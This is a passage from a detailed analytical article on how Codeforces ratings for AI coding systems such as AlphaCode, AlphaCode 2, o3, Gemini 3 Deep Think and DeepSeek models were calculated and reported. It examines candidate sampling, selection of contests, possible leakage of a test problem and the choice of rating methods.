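Leaving out such newcomers makes AlphaCode look less impressive. The 2024 count by 123gjweq2 includes only active users who had entered at least six contests. Their median rating was 1143, and 55% were below 1200, so a rating of 1238 would have been just inside the top 45%. Active users' ratings may have shifted between 2021 and 2024, but a difference this large shows that AlphaCode's ranking depends heavily on whether beginners are counted.

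The 54.3% figure is the better guide to how AlphaCode would do in a typical contest, because it is based on the people who actually took part. DeepMind put that figure in the paper's summary and in its public announcement, although 28% would have sounded much better. Li and colleagues also noted that programmers who enter contests are a self-selected group. In comments that GeekWire quoted in December 2022, the researchers said there was still a "massive gap" between AlphaCode and top programmers.

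### Are a million hidden attempts fair?

The number of candidates strongly affected how many problems AlphaCode could solve. Li and colleagues measured this on two sets of Codeforces problems newer than the training data. The table gives the percentage of problems that the largest model solved with clustering and at most ten submissions.

| Candidates per problem | Validation set (117 problems) | Test set (165 problems) |
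|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% | 29.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% | Not reported |

The growth is roughly log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in candidates adds about the same number of percentage points. If $S(k)$ is the percentage solved with $k$ candidates, then

$$S(k) \approx a + b \log_{10} k$$

On the validation set, *b* averages 4.4 points per tenfold increase in candidates. At that rate, raising the solve rate from 34.2% to 50% would take about 4,000 times as many candidates, or about four billion programs per problem. This estimate is optimistic because the curve flattens at the high end.

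These percentages are less reliable than the contest ranks. DeepMind's tests rarely accepted programs that gave wrong answers, but they often accepted programs that gave correct answers too slowly. In the comments on Una_Shem's post, one user reported that Codeforces accepted only one of seven programs that DeepMind's demonstration website had marked as correct. The contest results don't have this problem because they came from Codeforces' own judge.

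DeepMind described generating large numbers of programs and filtering them as a replacement for the trial and error of human contestants, who also write, run and correct programs before submitting one. Contest rules do not limit this private work. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, agreed that there was "nothing inherently unfair" about the method. But in *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022), he compared it to monkeys typing *Hamlet*, while conceding that DeepMind had trained the monkeys remarkably well.

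AlphaCode's method only partly resembles human trial and error. A person learns from a failed program and revises it, but AlphaCode generates its candidates separately, so a failed one does not help it write the next. It compensates with more computing power. Generating candidates is a legitimate part of how the system finds an answer, and the contest rank is a fair measure of the whole system, including its 7,500 chips. However, the rank is a poor measure of how good a single program from the model is likely to be, or of the results a user with ordinary computing resources would get.

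The method also depends on having example inputs with correct outputs to test against. Davis argued that human contestants could usually manage without the examples, with a little more work, but he estimated that AlphaCode's success rate would fall by a factor of about 100. He did not measure this, but it fits the finding that extra candidates are useless without the filter. Much ordinary programming starts without such examples, so AlphaCode's contest rank is weak evidence of how well it would do there.

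Davis also expected the number of candidates needed to grow exponentially with program length. He reasoned that if 20 lines need a million candidates, 200 lines might need $10^{60}$. This estimate assumes a fixed model. Li and colleagues found that larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in candidates, so a better model could reach the same solve rate with exponentially fewer candidates.

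## AlphaCode 2 and the choice of contests, 2023

In December 2023, Google DeepMind announced AlphaCode 2, the successor to AlphaCode. The *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) states that the new system solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, while the original solved 25% of them. The report estimates that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of entrants.

AlphaCode 2 still generates up to a million programs per problem and filters them down to at most ten submissions. The improvement came mainly from Gemini Pro, a Google language model that the team trained to write the programs and to estimate which of the remaining programs were most likely to be correct. With about 100 programs per problem, AlphaCode 2 did as well as AlphaCode had done with a million.

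The AlphaCode 2 report is seven pages long, compared with 74 for Li and colleagues' paper on AlphaCode. It leaves out the list of contests, the result in each one, and any estimate of how much the ranking would have changed with different timing. Outsiders had to work out most of this.

### How Google DeepMind arrived at 85%

The team simulated a time penalty by assuming that AlphaCode 2 would attempt the problems in order of difficulty and finish generating programs for the last one after two hours. If it gave six problems equal time, it would make its first submission after about 20 minutes. AlphaCode's simulated times had depended on a stated number of chips. The AlphaCode 2 report doesn't say how much hardware its schedule would need, only that the system is too costly to operate at scale.

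To get AlphaCode 2's percentile, the team divided each person's score by the best human score in the same contest. It averaged these relative scores at each rank over the 12 contests, then found the rank that matched AlphaCode 2's average score. The result is 87% in the report's chart but 85% in its text.

This method favors a system with uneven results, because scores rise slowly through most of the field and steeply near the top. Suppose that in each of two contests the median contestant gets 10% of the best score, the 90th percentile gets 30% and the 98th gets 50%. A system that gets 10% in one contest and 50% in the other has beaten 50% and 98% of entrants, an average of 74%. The method would instead average its scores to 30% and report the 90th percentile. The effect on AlphaCode 2's reported figure can't be calculated without its result in each contest, but the method probably raised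 it, since AlphaCode 2 beat more than 99.5% of entrants in its two best contests and did badly in some others.

### A reconstruction from public submissions

Google DeepMind submitted AlphaCode 2's programs to Codeforces' own judge, so anyone who found the accounts could read the programs. Within a day of the report's date, Horace He, a machine-learning engineer who posts on Codeforces as Chilli, had found the accounts and repeated the evaluation by hand.

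The accounts had names made of an adjective and a noun, usually an animal. They had submitted repeatedly to the same 12 contests, mostly between mid-October and November. Chilli picked one run, from the evening of 25 October, and recorded which problems it solved and how many failed submissions came before each success. He added time penalties based on the report's assumption and found the human rating that matched each result in the standings.

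He did this for 11 of the 12 contests. The run had solved 43% of the problems, as Google DeepMind reported, and its average performance rating was 1630 (given as "~1650" in his summary), about 400 points above AlphaCode's rating. Among the active users that 123gjweq2 counted in March 2024, about 75% were rated below 1400 and 94% below 1900, so 1630 fits reasonably well with a percentile in the 80s.

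A rating of 1630 does not fit the AlphaCode 2 report's description of the system as ranking "just between" Expert and Candidate Master. Those are Codeforces titles for ratings of 1600 to 1899 and 1900 to 2099, so the description suggests a rating near 1900, while 1630 is near the bottom of Expert.

The run's performance ratings also varied widely around the average, with 1104 in one contest and 2196 in another. A commenter on Chilli's post preferred the median to the average and estimated that a person rated 1778 would beat the system half the time. With so few contests and such uneven results, the difference between 1630 and 1778 is a fair indication of the rating's uncertainty.

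Chilli also checked whether he had happened to pick a weak run. Across all the accounts, he found that AlphaCode 2 had solved only two problems that this run had not, and the runs that solved them failed on others. This also answers the question of whether Google DeepMind reported the luckiest of many runs, because even a run that combined every success would have solved only two more problems than this one.

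### Who is missing from a Div. 2 field

Of the 12 contests, 11 were Div. 2 rounds and one was a combined round for both divisions. The report says only that the contests came from "either" type, which could suggest a more even mix.

Under rules that MikeMirzayanov announced, Div. 2 rounds usually have a rating limit of 2100, which drops to 1900 when a Div. 1 round runs in parallel. Stronger contestants may still take part unofficially, and organizers often invite them to, as PoPularPlusPlus (2023) did in *Codeforces Round #882 (Div 2)*, but they are not part of the official field. Beating 85% of an official Div. 2 field therefore means beating 85% of a group that excludes the best programmers on the site.

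Leaving out strong contestants raises the system's percentile, by an amount that can be roughly estimated. If a share *q* of potential entrants is missing and all of them would have beaten the system, a percentile *p* in the reduced field becomes $p(1-q)$ in the full one. About 6% of 123gjweq2's active users were rated 1900 or above, and putting all of them back would lower 85% to about 80%. The usual limit is 2100, so fewer people are missing than this assumes, but strong contestants also enter more often. If they made up 12% of entries, the percentile would be about 75%.

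Chilli's performance rating of 1630 should need less correction than Google DeepMind's 85% figure, because a performance rating accounts for how strong the other contestants were, though imperfectly for language models.

### Fast solutions to easy problems

AlphaCode 2's rating of 2196, from Codeforces Round 880, shows how much speed could matter. Everyone in the standings from that level down to about 1640 had solved the same problems. AlphaCode 2 ranked at the top of this group because it solved them sooner or with fewer failed submissions.

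Speed therefore raised the result in this round by as much as 556 points. If AlphaCode 2 had finished at the bottom of the group, its average over the 11 contests would have fallen by about 50 points, to 1580. The total effect over all the contests is probably larger, since Chilli found that the system generally solved easy problems much faster than people near its level. The set also included at least three Educational rounds, where speed would have less effect because time only breaks ties.

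Chilli thought it fair in some sense to give a machine credit for being fast, and he also calculated ratings on the assumption that it submitted everything at once. But nobody measured AlphaCode 2's speed, and the simulation assigned the times of its early solutions.

### Informative examples

Filtering on the example inputs removed about 95% of AlphaCode 2's programs and left about 50,000 per problem. How well the filter worked therefore depended heavily on how well the examples covered the difficult cases.

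Chilli noticed that the system submitted many wrong answers, all of which had presumably passed the examples. None of its runs solved problem 1834C, rated only 1200, despite many attempts. He guessed that the problem's examples were too uninformative for the filter to work. He also expected the system to do much worse on harder problems, where uninformative examples are more common. Apart from one remarkable exception, the only problems it solved above 1600 were rated 2200, 2100, 1800 and 1700.

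This would make the 85% figure too high as a forecast for contests with weaker examples, though not wrong for the contests used, where every contestant saw the same examples. Nobody has measured by how much, but in the technical report, the system scored above the 90th percentile when people improved its filtering by specifying extra properties that a correct program must have. Better filtering therefore raised the score by at least a few percentile points, and worse filtering could plausibly lower it by as much or more.

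### A round that stopped counting

Codeforces declared one of the contests, number 1814, unrated while it was still going on. *Educational Codeforces Round 146* (awoo, 2023) had announced it for 6 April. One contestant complained that it took more than twenty minutes to submit a solution to the second problem. Many people presumably stopped trying once the result no longer affected their ratings, and so scored lower than they otherwise would have.

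AlphaCode 2 would have ranked higher as a result, but one contest in twelve can't explain much of its 85% result. That figure is roughly a simple average of 12 percentiles. Even if AlphaCode 2 had beaten every entrant in contest 1814, removing that contest would lower the average only to about 83.6%.

### Did problem 1810G leak?

The exception was problem G of contest 1810, *CodeTON Round 4* (RDDCCD, 2023), the one combined round in the set. The problem is rated 3200, and only 21 people solved it during the contest. By the Elo formula, a person rated 1650 would have about one chance in 7,500 of solving it. AlphaCode 2 solved it and the round's three easiest problems, A, B and C, but none of those in between. Google used problem G to demonstrate the system in a video.

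The contest took place on 31 March, more than six months before the evaluation run. By then, the official tutorial and hundreds of discussions and programs could have been online, and a model trained on them would not need to solve the problems itself. Codeforces users compared AlphaCode 2's accepted programs with the tutorial's and found nearly identical loops and variable names, while several human solutions from the contest looked quite different. Others replied that independent programs are bound to look alike because the solution is so short.

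Rémi Leblond, one of the project's leads, answered that the models had never seen any of the test problems, their solutions or their tutorials. He gave several reasons:

- The team had searched the data used to train Gemini for this problem and its tutorial and found neither. The model also failed to recite them when tested.
- Gemini could not solve the problem before the additional training on contest problems, and that training used only data from well before the contest.
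- Very few of AlphaCode 2's programs for 1810G were correct. The success rate was several orders of magnitude lower than on problems it had trained on.
- The accepted programs resembled one another because they all came from one cluster, which the team had submitted repeatedly while debugging.

Leblond suspected that the system succeeded on its first submission because the problem's examples are unusually thorough, so that almost any program that passes them is correct. He also pointed out that the solution uses dynamic programming, a standard technique, and that related problems exist online.

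The low success rate is the best of these arguments. A model that had memorized the solution should have produced it often, and the team reported that AlphaCode 2 solved nearly 100% of the problems in its training data. A partial leak, such as a paraphrase of the main idea on another website, is harder to exclude, because a search for the exact problem could miss it. Leblond's account makes a leak of the whole solution unlikely, but outsiders could not repeat the team's checks because Google DeepMind did not publish the training data. Chilli remained somewhat concerned but accepted the reported results for his analysis.

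If problem G did leak, the solve rate would barely change without it, since 32 solved problems out of 77 is still 42%. The percentile could change more. If losing problem G had moved AlphaCode 2 from the top of that contest to the middle, a simple average over 12 contests would have fallen by about four percentile points. The report's method of averaging scores could make the drop larger, because a very hard problem is worth many points. Several Codeforces users asked Google DeepMind to enter AlphaCode 2 in live rounds, where no solution could have leaked.

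### A rule or a list

For AlphaCode, DeepMind used every contest with more than 5,000 participants in a four-week period, so readers can reconstruct the list. The AlphaCode 2 report states, "We selected 12 recent contests with more than 8000 participants". Without dates, that description is not enough to identify the contests.

Chilli asked why the contests were not consecutive and why the latest was from June, although the evaluation took place in October and November. His example was contest 1844, which the team skipped while using 1841 and 1845. This example is weaker than it looks because Codeforces does not number contests in date order. Contest 1845 took place on 29 June (awoo, 2023, *Educational Codeforces Round 151*), while duality (2023) announced contest 1844 for 11 July. A cutoff at the end of June would explain why the team skipped 1844.

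There is better evidence that the team left some contests out. One Codeforces contestant finished below 8,000th place in ten Div. 2 rounds between 2 April and 18 June 2023, so each round had more than 8,000 participants. Chilli names four contests from the set that are not among those ten. At least 14 contests between 31 March and 29 June therefore met the stated conditions, but Google DeepMind used only 12.

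Leaving out contests can bias the result in either direction. If AlphaCode 2 would have finished in the middle of the field in two missing contests, including them would lower a simple average of 85% to 80%. Choosing contests by their results has a larger effect when a system's performance is as uneven as AlphaCode 2's. If its performance ratings vary from contest to contest with a standard deviation of 300 points, dropping the worst two of 14 contests would typically raise its average rating by about 70 points.

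Nothing suggests that Google DeepMind tried many contests and kept the best. Chilli found no sign of extensive tests on other contests, though the team could have run them privately. There may have been a practical reason for leaving contests out, but the report gives none. The comparison with the original AlphaCode is safer than the percentile because both systems faced the same 77 problems, so an easy set would help both.

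A rule for choosing contests can still favor a system even if it is fixed in advance. A rule such as "all Div. 2 rounds in May" would have left out the strongest programmers, as the actual list did. But readers could see and estimate the bias, and the developer could not drop a contest after seeing the result. Using a single well-known event has the same advantage, as when Google DeepMind (2025) tested a later Gemini model on the problems from that year's world finals for university teams.

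## OpenAI o3's Codeforces rating of 2724

In December 2024, a year after AlphaCode 2, OpenAI announced o3, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers, and gave its Codeforces rating as 2727. Chilli had estimated AlphaCode 2's rating at about 1630. robinyqc pointed out on Codeforces that fewer than 200 active users had a higher rating than o3.

In the announcement, OpenAI said almost nothing about how it had arrived at the number. Another user, di_z, complained that nobody knew which problems o3 had solved, whether they were new or old, or whether OpenAI had used virtual participation, and suggested letting o3 enter live rounds. The best available clue was a September 2024 post about an earlier model, which sberens quotes. In it, OpenAI wrote that its simulated contests "closely matched competition rules and allowed for 10 submissions".

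### Reaching 2727 without solving 2700-rated problems

That sentence does not include how OpenAI counted solving time in the score. Because a problem is worth fewer points with each passing minute, a model that answers at once could match the total of a person rated 2727 while solving fewer or easier problems.

raoxj (2024), in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, worked out how much easier they could be. For each of eight recent rounds, raoxj looked up the score of the contestant whose performance rating was closest to 2727. The calculation then assumed a solver that takes the problems in order of difficulty and gets each one right on the first attempt, within the first minute. How far down the list would it have to go to match that score?

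The required number of problems is rarely whole, so raoxj expressed the remainder as a chance of solving the last one. In Codeforces Round 990, for example, the solver must solve the first two problems and have an 83% chance of solving the third. The table gives the results for six of the rounds. Its final column shows a second calculation, which assumes one failed submission on every problem.

| Round | Score to match | Rating of the last problem needed | Chance needed | Chance needed with failures |
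|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 975 (Div. 1) | 3,120 | 2200 | 75% | 88% |
| Round 980 (Div. 1) | 2,532 | 2400 | 69% | 79% |
| Round 990 (Div. 1) | 2,492 | 2100 | 83% | 93% |
| CodeTON Round 9 (Div. 1 + 2) | 7,973 | 2200 | 72% | 83% |
| Refact.ai Match 1 (Div. 1 + 2) | 9,801 | 2500 | 43% | 53% |
| Global Round 27 (Div. 1 + 2) | 5,917 | 2500 | 30% | 43% |

In rounds held only for Div. 1, an instant solver could therefore reach 2727 with roughly a 60 to 80% chance of solving problems rated 2100 to 2400, and without solving anything harder. By the Elo formula, a person with that rating would do better on the same problems, with about an 87% chance of solving one rated 2400 and a 97% chance of solving one rated 2100.

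This was a calculation of what the number could mean, not a measurement of o3, and raoxj called the result extremely impressive even on this reading. But it showed that "2727" could describe two very different systems, one that solves 2700-rated problems about half the time and one that never solves them but solves the rest very quickly.

### The median solver's score

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which OpenAI published in February 2025, gives o3's rating as 2724 and explains the method in an appendix. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem during the contest with the same number of failed submissions, so o3 got no credit for its own speed.

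If the median person who solved a 2,000-point problem without a failed submission did so in minute 90 of a two-hour round, that person would have got 1,280 points. A model that solved it in minute 5 would have got 1,960, but under OpenAI's rule it also gets 1,280.

OpenAI notes that this choice gave o3 a lower rating than its real thinking times would have, assuming enough processors to generate all the candidates at once. The rule also puts o3 at a slight disadvantage to people of its strength. Nearly everyone in a round solves the easy problems, so their median solver is an ordinary entrant, who takes longer than someone rated 2700 would.

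o3 got no bonus for speed, so it had to solve harder problems than raoxj's instant solver. The paper lists the outcome for all 102 problems, and the table below groups them by problem rating. The last column shows how many problems a contestant rated 2724 should solve according to the Elo curve.

| Problem rating | Problems | Solved by o3 | Expected at 2724 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2000 | 38 | 37 | 38 |
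| 2000–2400 | 22 | 20 | 21 |
| 2500–2900 | 18 | 13 | 9 |
| 3000 and above | 24 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 102 | 73 | 69 |

o3 solved more problems rated around 2700 than its rating predicts. raoxj's suspicion was reasonable in December, but it turned out not to apply to o3.

The results were still less regular than a strong person's would be. o3 solved problems rated 3300 and 3400 but failed on one rated 2000. (It also missed two others with ratings of 1900 and 2000, but these were the last problems of their rounds and came straight after problems rated 3500, so their ratings are probably wrong.)

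The median rule also doesn't clearly cover every case. o3 solved problem 2002F1 on its ninth submission. Probably few people, if any, solved it after exactly eight failures, and the paper doesn't explain how o3 is scored in such a case. This hardly affects o3's rating because it involves only one problem in 102, but it would matter more for a system that solves many problems almost nobody else can.

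AlphaCode's rank depended on the assumed number of chips, but OpenAI's method gives o3 the same score whether it takes ten minutes or ten days. This is convenient for comparing models, but assumes o3 would have finished within the contest. OpenAI reports that o3 is fast compared with people, but doesn't say how many processors it needs to reach that speed.

### Twelve rounds and one exclusion

The test covered 12 rounds held between 23 December 2023 and 30 August 2024. All took place after o3's training data ended, and OpenAI also searched the data for similar problems. Although the test was retrospective, a leak like the one Codeforces users suspected with AlphaCode 2 is much less likely.

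The paper describes all twelve contests as "Division 1", but only four were separate Div. 1 rounds. The other eight were combined rounds, which also included problems rated 800 or 900. The twelve contests had a stronger field than the Div. 2 rounds that made up most of AlphaCode 2's test. OpenAI had tracked o3's progress during training mainly with Div. 2 problems, and built the harder set when o3's results on them became very good.

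OpenAI left out one contest because it contained an interactive problem, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge, and grading it was inconvenient. Language models have done badly on such problems in later tests, so the exclusion probably helped o3, though the effect should be small. If o3 had performed 600 points below its average in a thirteenth contest, a simple average would have dropped by about 46 points.

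Otherwise OpenAI included every Div. 1 problem from after the cutoff "to which we had access at the time". This is better than Google DeepMind's description for AlphaCode 2, "12 recent contests", because OpenAI also named the contests. But an outsider still couldn't apply OpenAI's rule. For example, the list has no round between 6 January and March 2024, and a reader can't tell whether there were none or OpenAI lacked access to them.

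OpenAI followed AlphaCode in allowing ten submissions per problem. It ran each submission on the full set of tests, so o3, like a virtual contestant, could resubmit after failures that the pretests would have missed. This helped very little, since 62 of the 73 problems o3 solved needed only one submission.

### From places to a rating

The scores gave o3 a place in each contest. To turn twelve places into one rating, OpenAI looked for the number that makes all of them most likely together. Let $P_{c,i}(r)$ be the Elo chance that a contestant rated *r* beats person *i* in contest *c*, and let $y_{c,i}$ be 1 if o3 did beat that person and 0 if it did not. If contest *c* has $n_c$ entrants and every contest has equal weight, the most likely rating is the *r* for which

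$$\sum_{c=1}^{12} \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} P_{c,i}(r) = \sum_{c=1}^{12} \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} y_{c,i}$$

In other words, the average expected share of opponents beaten across the contests must equal the actual share. For a single contest, this reduces to the expected-rank equation that Quan and colleagues use.

Over several contests, OpenAI's pooled method gives a different rating from averaging separate performance ratings, as Chilli did for AlphaCode 2. Suppose a system enters two contests, each with 1,000 people rated 1400, and 10 people finish ahead of it in one and 100 in the other. Its performance ratings are 2198 and 1782, which average 1990, but the pooled equation gives 1894. An occasional very good result raises the rating more under averaging than under the pooled method, so two developers whose systems had identical standings could publish ratings about 100 points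 apart. OpenAI checked that its method recovers the known ratings of human contestants.

### Six correct programs out of 1,162

o3 generated 1,162 candidate solutions for each problem. A learned scoring function, which estimates how good an answer is, ranked them, and OpenAI submitted up to ten from the top of the list. The paper lists how many of the 1,162 were correct for each problem, so readers can separate the ranking's contribution from the model's.

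Problem 1916E, rated 2300, is the clearest case. Only 6 of its 1,162 candidates were correct. Ten picks at random would include at least one of them with probability

$$1 - \frac{\binom{1156}{10}}{\binom{1162}{10}} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{6}{1162}\right)^{10} \approx 0.05$$

The ranked entry solved it on the first submission, for which a random pick has a chance of about one in 194.

For eight of the 73 solved problems, ten random picks would have had a 20% or lower chance of success. These eight include 1943D2 and 1967D, both rated 2800. On average, random picks would have solved fewer than one of the eight.

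For six problems, o3 produced at least one correct program, but the ranking put none of the correct ones among the ten that OpenAI submitted. One of these problems was 2002F2, which had seven correct candidates, one more than 1916E. The 2000-rated problem that o3 failed had one correct candidate.

The same figures show how o3 would have done with other selection methods. The table's third column gives the rating at which a contestant would be expected to solve that many problems, given the problems' ratings. This estimate ignores time and failed submissions and is about 100 points too high for the actual entry, so only the differences between rows mean much.

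| What OpenAI submits for each problem | Problems solved, of 102 | Rating that fits |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate at random | 46 | 2110 |
| Ten candidates at random | 62 | 2530 |
| The top-ranked candidate | 62 | 2530 |
| The ten top-ranked candidates (the actual entry) | 73 | 2830 |
| Every candidate | 79 | 3000 |

Submitting one program chosen by ranking did as well as submitting ten chosen at random. With ten submissions per problem, choosing by ranking instead of at random solved 11 more problems, a gain of around 300 rating points.

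### Three ratings for o1-ioi

OpenAI measured the effect of selection directly on an earlier system. Its first reasoning model, o1, had a rating of 1673. OpenAI then trained o1 further on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and called the result o1-ioi. The new model had three Codeforces ratings, depending on how OpenAI chose its submissions:

- 1807 for the model without extra selection, better than 93% of competitors
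- 2092 with a filter that rejects any program that fails the public example tests (96th percentile)
- 2214 with the full selection method built for the olympiad (98th percentile)

The full method uses clustering, as AlphaCode's did, but a score based partly on a learned function decides which clusters to submit from first.

Selection added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating, three times the 134 points that separate it from o1 without selection. Most of the gain came from the simplest step, running each program on the examples in the problem statement, which raised the rating from 1807 to 2092. The other 122 points required a much more complex procedure. Running the examples takes almost no compute and any human contestant does it, so 2092 is arguably a fairer figure for o1-ioi than 1807.

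### Does the rating belong to the model?

OpenAI contrasts o3 with AlphaCode and o1-ioi because o3 "does not depend on coding-specific test-time strategies defined by humans". o3 learned to check its own work, often by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of the faster program it would submit. This checking happens while o3 generates a single candidate, so it is part of the model in the same way that a habit of testing is part of a person.

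OpenAI's statement is accurate because nobody wrote the scoring rules by hand, but the 2724 still comes from a large search that produced 1,162 candidates, followed by selection with a scoring function. The paper mentions this only in an appendix, not in the main text where it gives the Codeforces result.

There is a good case for crediting o3 with the full rating anyway. As with AlphaCode, contest rules do not limit private drafts, and a company that wants a hard problem solved can pay for many of them. As a measure of what OpenAI could do in late 2024 with money to spend, 2724 is the right number, or may be too low because of the time rule.

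The 2724 rating does not measure how well o3 does when someone sends it a problem and gets one answer back. That person would have received a correct program for about 46 of these 102 problems. For problem 1916E, they would have had to ask almost 200 times on average to get a correct program, and would then have needed a way to recognize it. OpenAI also tested an early checkpoint, a version of o3 saved during training, so the rating may not apply to the version customers later used.

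However, selection alone does not explain o3's improvement over OpenAI's earlier models. Ten random candidates from o3 would have solved enough problems for a rating of about 2400 to 2500, while o1-ioi got 1807 without selection and 2214 with full selection. Comparing o1's 1673 with o3's 2724 mixes the effects of better training and better selection. The fairer comparison is the one OpenAI makes in the paper, between o1-ioi's 2214 and o3's 2724, because both systems generated many candidates and chose among them.

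### The top 200 of the active users

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* puts 2724 at the 99.8th percentile. That percentile is relative to Codeforces' leaderboard of active participants, which leaves out people who have stopped competing.

The choice of population makes a large difference for weak models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which lacks the special training in reasoning, had a rating of 808. The paper places this at the 11th percentile of active users, but it would be well above the 15th in Quan and colleagues' list of all rated users. The gap is small for o1-ioi, whose rating of 1807 is at the 93rd percentile of active users and the 95th of all rated users. Near the top, the choice of population hardly affects the percentile, and "top 200" is more informative than a percentile.

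OpenAI also made a comparison that does not depend on ratings, plotting the share of problems solved by each person who had entered at least eight of the twelve contests. The best of them solved more than 85%, against about 72% for o3. This comparison gives no credit for speed, though the people still had to finish within the round. OpenAI therefore wrote in February 2025 that the very best human competitors remained much stronger than o3. A year later, developers were reporting ratings for their models that only a few people in the world have.

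### Codeforces ratings in 2026

On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on hard questions. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced a "staggering" Codeforces rating of 3455 but did not state the test conditions. A Codeforces user, dhuamanilu (2026), noted that the benchmark results were labelled "No tools", meaning the model could not run its programs before submitting them, and asked whether anyone had tried the model on recent Div. 1 rounds.

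A separate document, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), describes the test conditions. The test used the 222 problems from contests between April and October 2025 that were rated above 1500 on clist.by, an independent website that tracks programming contests. Google DeepMind computed the result itself from a single attempt at each problem.

A single attempt is much stricter than ten submissions chosen from 1,162 candidates. Leaving out the easy problems should not matter much, since a model at this level rarely fails them. But the document does not explain how Google DeepMind treated time or turned the results into a rating. Without the easy problems, it could not have computed ordinary contest scores unless it assumed that the model solved them. It may instead have estimated the rating from the difficulty of the problems the model solved. Nearly all the information would then come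 from the hardest problems, because a contestant rated 3455 should solve a 2500-rated problem more than 99% of the time.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed far more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a rating of 3206 for its strongest model at the highest reasoning setting, which it says would rank 23rd among people on the Codeforces leaderboard. DeepSeek used 14 Div. 1 contests with 114 problems, held between May and November 2025, and followed OpenAI's rule of giving the model the median human score.

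DeepSeek's method differed from OpenAI's mainly in that it did not rank the candidates. The model wrote 32 programs per problem, and DeepSeek drew ten at random, put them in random order, and calculated the model's expected rating over all possible draws. The 3206 is therefore much closer to a rating of the model alone than o3's 2724 was. On the rough scale above, the comparable figure for o3 is 2530, or somewhat less.

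The amount of computation still affects the rating, but through the length of the reasoning instead of the number of candidates. At the "High" setting, with a limit of 128,000 tokens (pieces of words), the same DeepSeek model had a rating of 2919. Using the "Max" setting and raising the limit to 384,000 tokens added 287 points. A rating reported without the reasoning setting is now about as incomplete as one reported without the number of candidates was in 2022.

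DeepSeek judged the programs with tests written by its own experts, while OpenAI had the complete set of tests for each problem and checked some solutions on the Codeforces judge. If DeepSeek's experts missed a difficult case, wrong programs would pass and the rating would be too high.

| | o3 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 2724 | 3455 | 3206 |
| Problems | 102, from 12 named contests | 222, all rated above 1500 | 114, from 14 contests |
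| Candidates per problem | 1,162 | One attempt | 32 |
| Choice of submissions | Ten, by learned ranking | None | Ten, at random |
| Time | Median human solver | Not stated | Median human solver |
| Judging | Full tests, with checks on Codeforces | Not stated | Tests by DeepSeek's experts |
| Rating method | Most likely rating over all contests | Not stated | Average of contest ratings |

Some smaller projects have reported their results more carefully than the large announcements. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an Nvidia model, lists results for each of 40 rounds from January to July 2025, with up to eight submissions per problem. It gives separate results for the model with and without Python code execution. *Solvita* (2026), which describes a programming system built around existing language models, states that its rating is an estimate from particular contests, not an official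 account rating. That distinction applies to every rating in the table but is missing from most headlines.

The 249-point gap between Gemini 3 Deep Think and DeepSeek's model is weak evidence about which is the better programmer, because the two developers used different problems and allowed different numbers of attempts, and only one of them explained how it scored time. DeepSeek's own comparison is more useful because it put several models through one procedure. It rated OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 3168 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3052. But the 38-point lead of DeepSeek's model over GPT-5.4 means an expected score of only about 55%. Zheng and colleagues found that submitting the same programs in a different order could change a model's rating in a single contest by as much as 394 points. DeepSeek averaged out this effect, and Google DeepMind avoided it by allowing one attempt.

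## Studies that rate the same models again

Developers produced most of the ratings discussed so far, each using its own contests and rules. Outsiders can repeat such a test only if they can run the model. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek first gave its Codeforces rating as 2029. In May the company listed the same model at 1530, and in June outside researchers rated it 1442. By the Elo formula, a person rated 2029 would beat one rated 1442 about 97% of the time.

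### DeepSeek's two tests

The 2029 rating comes from DeepSeek's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company used ten Div. 2 contests and had experts write the test cases. The model generated 16 answers per problem, each up to 32,768 tokens long. The paper doesn't name the contests or state how many answers the model could submit or how the score treated time.

The 1530 appears in DeepSeek's model card for an updated version, DeepSeek-R1-0528. *When Elo Lies*, the 2026 study that found large gaps between divisions, treats it as a downward revision of the 2029. But the copy of the card that NVIDIA hosts labels the row "Codeforces-Div1". DeepSeek had moved to harder contests and doubled the length limit, so the 1530 comes from a second test and doesn't correct the first result. The updated model scored 1930 on that second test, 400 points more than the original. Comparing the 1930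 with January's 2029 would wrongly suggest that the update had made the model worse.

### CodeElo: one procedure for every model

In January 2025, Quan and colleagues tried to end this confusion with CodeElo, which rates every model by the same procedure. They rated 33 models on 54 contests. A bot submits each program to the Codeforces judge, which has the full set of tests and can handle problems with several correct answers. About 30 of the 100 problems the team sampled had several correct answers.

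The other rules involved more judgment:

- A model gets up to eight attempts per problem. The team thinks this limit lowers ratings slightly.
- The score assumes that the model submits everything in the first minute. It loses points for failed attempts but none for time, which raises its rating.
- The team dropped Div. 1 contests because most models could not solve even the easiest problems in them.
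- The prompt asks for C++. Left to choose, nearly all the models wrote Python more than 95% of the time, but every model that the team compared in both languages did better in C++, which runs faster.

OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest overall rating, 1578. Its rating was 1197 in combined rounds, 1541 in Div. 2, 1906 in Div. 3 and 1792 in Div. 4. The overall rating mostly reflects Div. 2 because 33 of the 54 contests were Div. 2 rounds. Testing the model only on Div. 3 rounds would have raised its rating by more than 300 points.

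Most models' ratings varied from contest to contest with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points. Averaging over 54 contests reduces the uncertainty to about 50 points. With ten contests, as in DeepSeek's test, it would be roughly 95 to 160.

CodeElo did not include R1, but DeepSeek's own test of R1 had also rated o1-mini, at 1820. That is 279 points higher than CodeElo's Div. 2 rating for o1-mini, so DeepSeek's test probably inflated the ratings of other companies' models too.

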